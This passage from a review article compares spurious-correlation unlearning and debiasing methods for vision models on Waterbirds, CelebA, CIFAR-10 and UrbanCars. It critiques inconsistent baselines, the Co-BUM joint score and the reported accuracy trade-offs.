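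Hakemi and colleagues also edited ready-made vision transformers (ViT-B/16), which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. Worst-group accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.6% on Waterbirds and from 94.1% to 95.4% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by less than a point. These models had much less room to improve, and even before editing, the Waterbirds model did better than JTT did with a ResNet-50.

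The paper reports no shortcut error rate, background probe or restoration test. Its other evidence on spurious features consists of heatmaps and two-dimensional plots of the representations. The heatmaps cover only images that the original network misclassified and the edited network classified correctly, so they cannot show what happened when the edit failed.

A probe would add little, because the edit leaves the representation unchanged. The restoration test would be more useful, since a single changed weight may offset the background's influence on typical images but not on others. This test would need labelled images, the existing representations and the edited head, but no further training.

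### Why the two comparisons cannot be merged

It would be tempting to put Fictitious Class Removal's 93.2% on Waterbirds beside A-SSD's 36.8%. But the two papers also report very different worst-group accuracies for the methods they share:

| Method | Waterbirds, Lu and Ji | Waterbirds, Hakemi and colleagues | CelebA, Lu and Ji | CelebA, Hakemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% | 75.3% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
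| JTT | 30.3% | 86.7% | 78.5% | 88.0% |
| GroupDRO | 64.0% | 91.4% | 82.6% | 88.9% |
| DFR | 81.3% | 92.9% | 81.7% | 88.3% |

Comparing gains over ordinary training does not help. DFR gains 69.5 points on Waterbirds in one paper and 17.6 in the other.

The amount of training data is probably not the main cause of the gap between the two papers' results. Lu and Ji trained on a tenth of the CelebA training images, yet the results are closer on CelebA than on Waterbirds, where Lu and Ji list the standard training set. They may have trained on slightly less than the full Waterbirds set, because the restoration test needs held-out images. If that test used at least 20 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, at most 36 remained for training. But Kirichenko and colleagues reached 38.4% on their version of Waterbirds with no conflicting images in training, so holding out images can't fully explain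 a score of 11.8%.

Model selection should have had the opposite effect and raised the score, because Lu and Ji kept the saved version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images.

Training settings are a more likely cause, but Lu and Ji do not give the learning rate, the number of passes or the weight decay (the penalty on large weights). Too little training could explain a low score, since the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified only 7.1% of its worst group correctly after one pass. But such a network might simply call most birds landbirds. If Lu and Ji used the standard test set, their figures imply that their network also misclassified about 43% of landbirds on water, so it evidently relied heavily on the background.

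DFR shows the smallest disagreement on Waterbirds. It replaces the head and keeps the representation, so the two ordinary networks may have learned similar representations but used them differently.

Hakemi and colleagues do not describe how they trained their ordinary network either. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they report no standard deviation for JTT or for DFR with ExMap, which suggests that they took at least some results from other papers. In that case, even the rows of their table come from different training setups.

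Both papers tested DFR, so their other methods can be compared indirectly by their distance from it, though this is more reasonable on CelebA than on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO is 1.5 points below DFR in one paper and 17.3 below it in the other, so DFR is not a stable reference. On CelebA, GroupDRO is 0.6 and 0.9 points above DFR. Fictitious Class Removal is 3.4 points below DFR on CelebA, and A-SalUn is 1.1 above it. But A-SalUn then lost 28.9 points in the restoration test, which no one has run on Fictitious Class Removal.

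### A joint score and what it can hide

Aylapuram and colleagues tested their forgetting methods on three problems: bird species photographed from far away (CUB-200), a red patch on half the birds in CIFAR-10, and the link between gender and smiling in CelebA. They used a ResNet-18 and compared each method with the biased network and with exact retraining.

The table uses two measures of bias. Demographic parity compares how often two groups receive a given prediction, such as how often the network labels women and men as smiling. Equalised odds compares the groups' error rates among images of the same true class. The table gives the reduction in each gap relative to the biased network, so a negative number means the gap grew.

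| Problem | Method | Accuracy on forget set | Test accuracy | Parity gap reduced by | Odds gap reduced by | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | Biased network | 80.7% | 78.7% | – | – | – |
| | Exact retraining | 17.7% | 63.0% | 94.5% | 51.7% | – |
| | Gradient ascent | 37.0% | 64.4% | 93.8% | 41.8% | 0.71 |
| | LoRA | 77.8% | 57.5% | 88.5% | −11.1% | 0.11 |
| | SCRUB | 67.7% | 45.7% | 91.9% | 8.5% | 0.38 |
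| | Fast Model Debiasing | 66.8% | 65.1% | 94.9% | 46.6% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Biased network | 99.8% | 85.5% | – | – | – |
| | Exact retraining | 14.1% | 75.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | – |
| | Gradient ascent | 45.3% | 78.3% | −9.5% | −9.5% | 0.39 |
| | LoRA | 48.7% | 79.0% | 30.3% | 30.3% | 0.50 |
| | SCRUB | 45.3% | 84.7% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 0.46 |
| | Fast Model Debiasing | 74.7% | 80.4% | −34.7% | −34.7% | 0.38 |
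| CelebA | Biased network | 96.0% | 94.2% | – | – | – |
| | Exact retraining | 87.3% | 92.3% | −29.6% | 1.5% | – |
| | Gradient ascent | 3.4% | 50.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 0.77 |
| | LoRA | 70.5% | 88.3% | −11.8% | 18.8% | 0.54 |
| | SCRUB | 79.2% | 91.0% | 57.6% | −71.1% | 0.42 |

The joint score, Co-BUM, is a weighted harmonic mean of five quantities:

Co-BUM = Σ *α*<sub>i</sub> / Σ (*α*<sub>i</sub> / *q*<sub>i</sub>)

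where each *q*<sub>i</sub> is the value for one quantity and *α*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. Forgetting, privacy and speed have a weight of 1 each, while accuracy and fairness have 0.25 each. (Privacy here means how hard it is to tell whether an image was in the training set.) If a method scores 1 on everything else but keeps only half the accuracy of the retrained network, its joint score is still 3.5/3.75, or 0.93.

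Gradient ascent has the highest joint score in the table, 0.77 on CelebA, but its test accuracy is only 50.9% on a two-class task. A network that labeled nearly everyone "not smiling" would produce this pattern, because women and men would get the same answer and both gaps would almost vanish. Neither of the other two methods reduced both gaps on CelebA, which is also not visible from the joint score.

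The published scores also do not match the published formula, which defines forgetting as 1 minus the ratio of the edited network's accuracy on the forget set to the retrained network's. On CUB-200 and CIFAR-10, every method's edited network was more accurate on the forget set than the retrained network, so the formula gives every method a negative score. The published scores are positive, so Aylapuram and colleagues must have calculated them differently.

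Low accuracy on the forget set is as poor a goal for birds with a red patch as it is for waterbirds on water. After exact retraining, the network recognised only 14.1% of the patched birds, and test accuracy fell by about ten points, roughly the drop expected from losing one class in ten. Retraining may therefore have made the network worse at recognising birds in general.

The two fairness measures equal each other in every CIFAR-10 row, which would happen if the researchers had compared only birds that have the patch with birds that don't. That comparison could not show whether the network still labels other objects with the patch as birds.

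The largest reductions in the parity gap came with test accuracy losses of 13.6 points on CUB-200, 6.5 on CIFAR-10 and 43.3 on CelebA, although Aylapuram and colleagues describe their gains as coming with "minimal accuracy loss". SCRUB on CIFAR-10 fits that description better, with a modest 22% reduction in both gaps and a loss of only 0.8 points.

### Later comparisons

Work published in 2026 has added new test results but has not compared the methods under the same tests. Kwon and colleagues' Waterbirds results for CUPID do not belong in this comparison because CUPID forgets a class rather than a spurious feature.

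*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces PURGE and tests it on Waterbirds with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The best version of PURGE reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 54.4% for ordinary training and 73.7% for GroupDRO. But fine-tuning CLIP on data derived from Waterbirds, without any unlearning, reached 77.1%.

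Unlike the methods that forget waterbirds on water, the best version of PURGE forgets images of the background without the object and retains images of the object without its usual background. For waterbirds, that would mean unlearning the label "waterbird" for landbirds on water and retaining waterbirds on land. Because that label is wrong for landbirds, forgetting it does not conflict with the task.

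The method leaves the aligned images out of training. If it did the same on Waterbirds, the network saw waterbirds only on land and landbirds only on water, and could have learned to link each type of bird to the opposite background. The average accuracy of 90.9% makes a complete reversal unlikely, but the paper doesn't report accuracy by group or a restoration test for Waterbirds.

All the comparisons so far involve one known spurious feature at a time. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, used UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. They trained a linear head on CLIP's fixed representation, and it reached 38.7% in the worst group. PRISM, which uses a language model to name likely spurious features and then removes them from the representation, lowered this to 3.2%.

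The published percentages are consistent with a worst group of 62 images, which would mean 2 were classified correctly with PRISM and 24 with the unedited representation. Giving PRISM the names of the two true features raised worst-group accuracy only to 17.7%. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for the two features overlap, with a cosine of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other for the head to use, but they did not test this explanation separately. PRISM also lowered overall accuracy from 81.2% to 61.5%, so it may have removed some of the information that identifies the cars.
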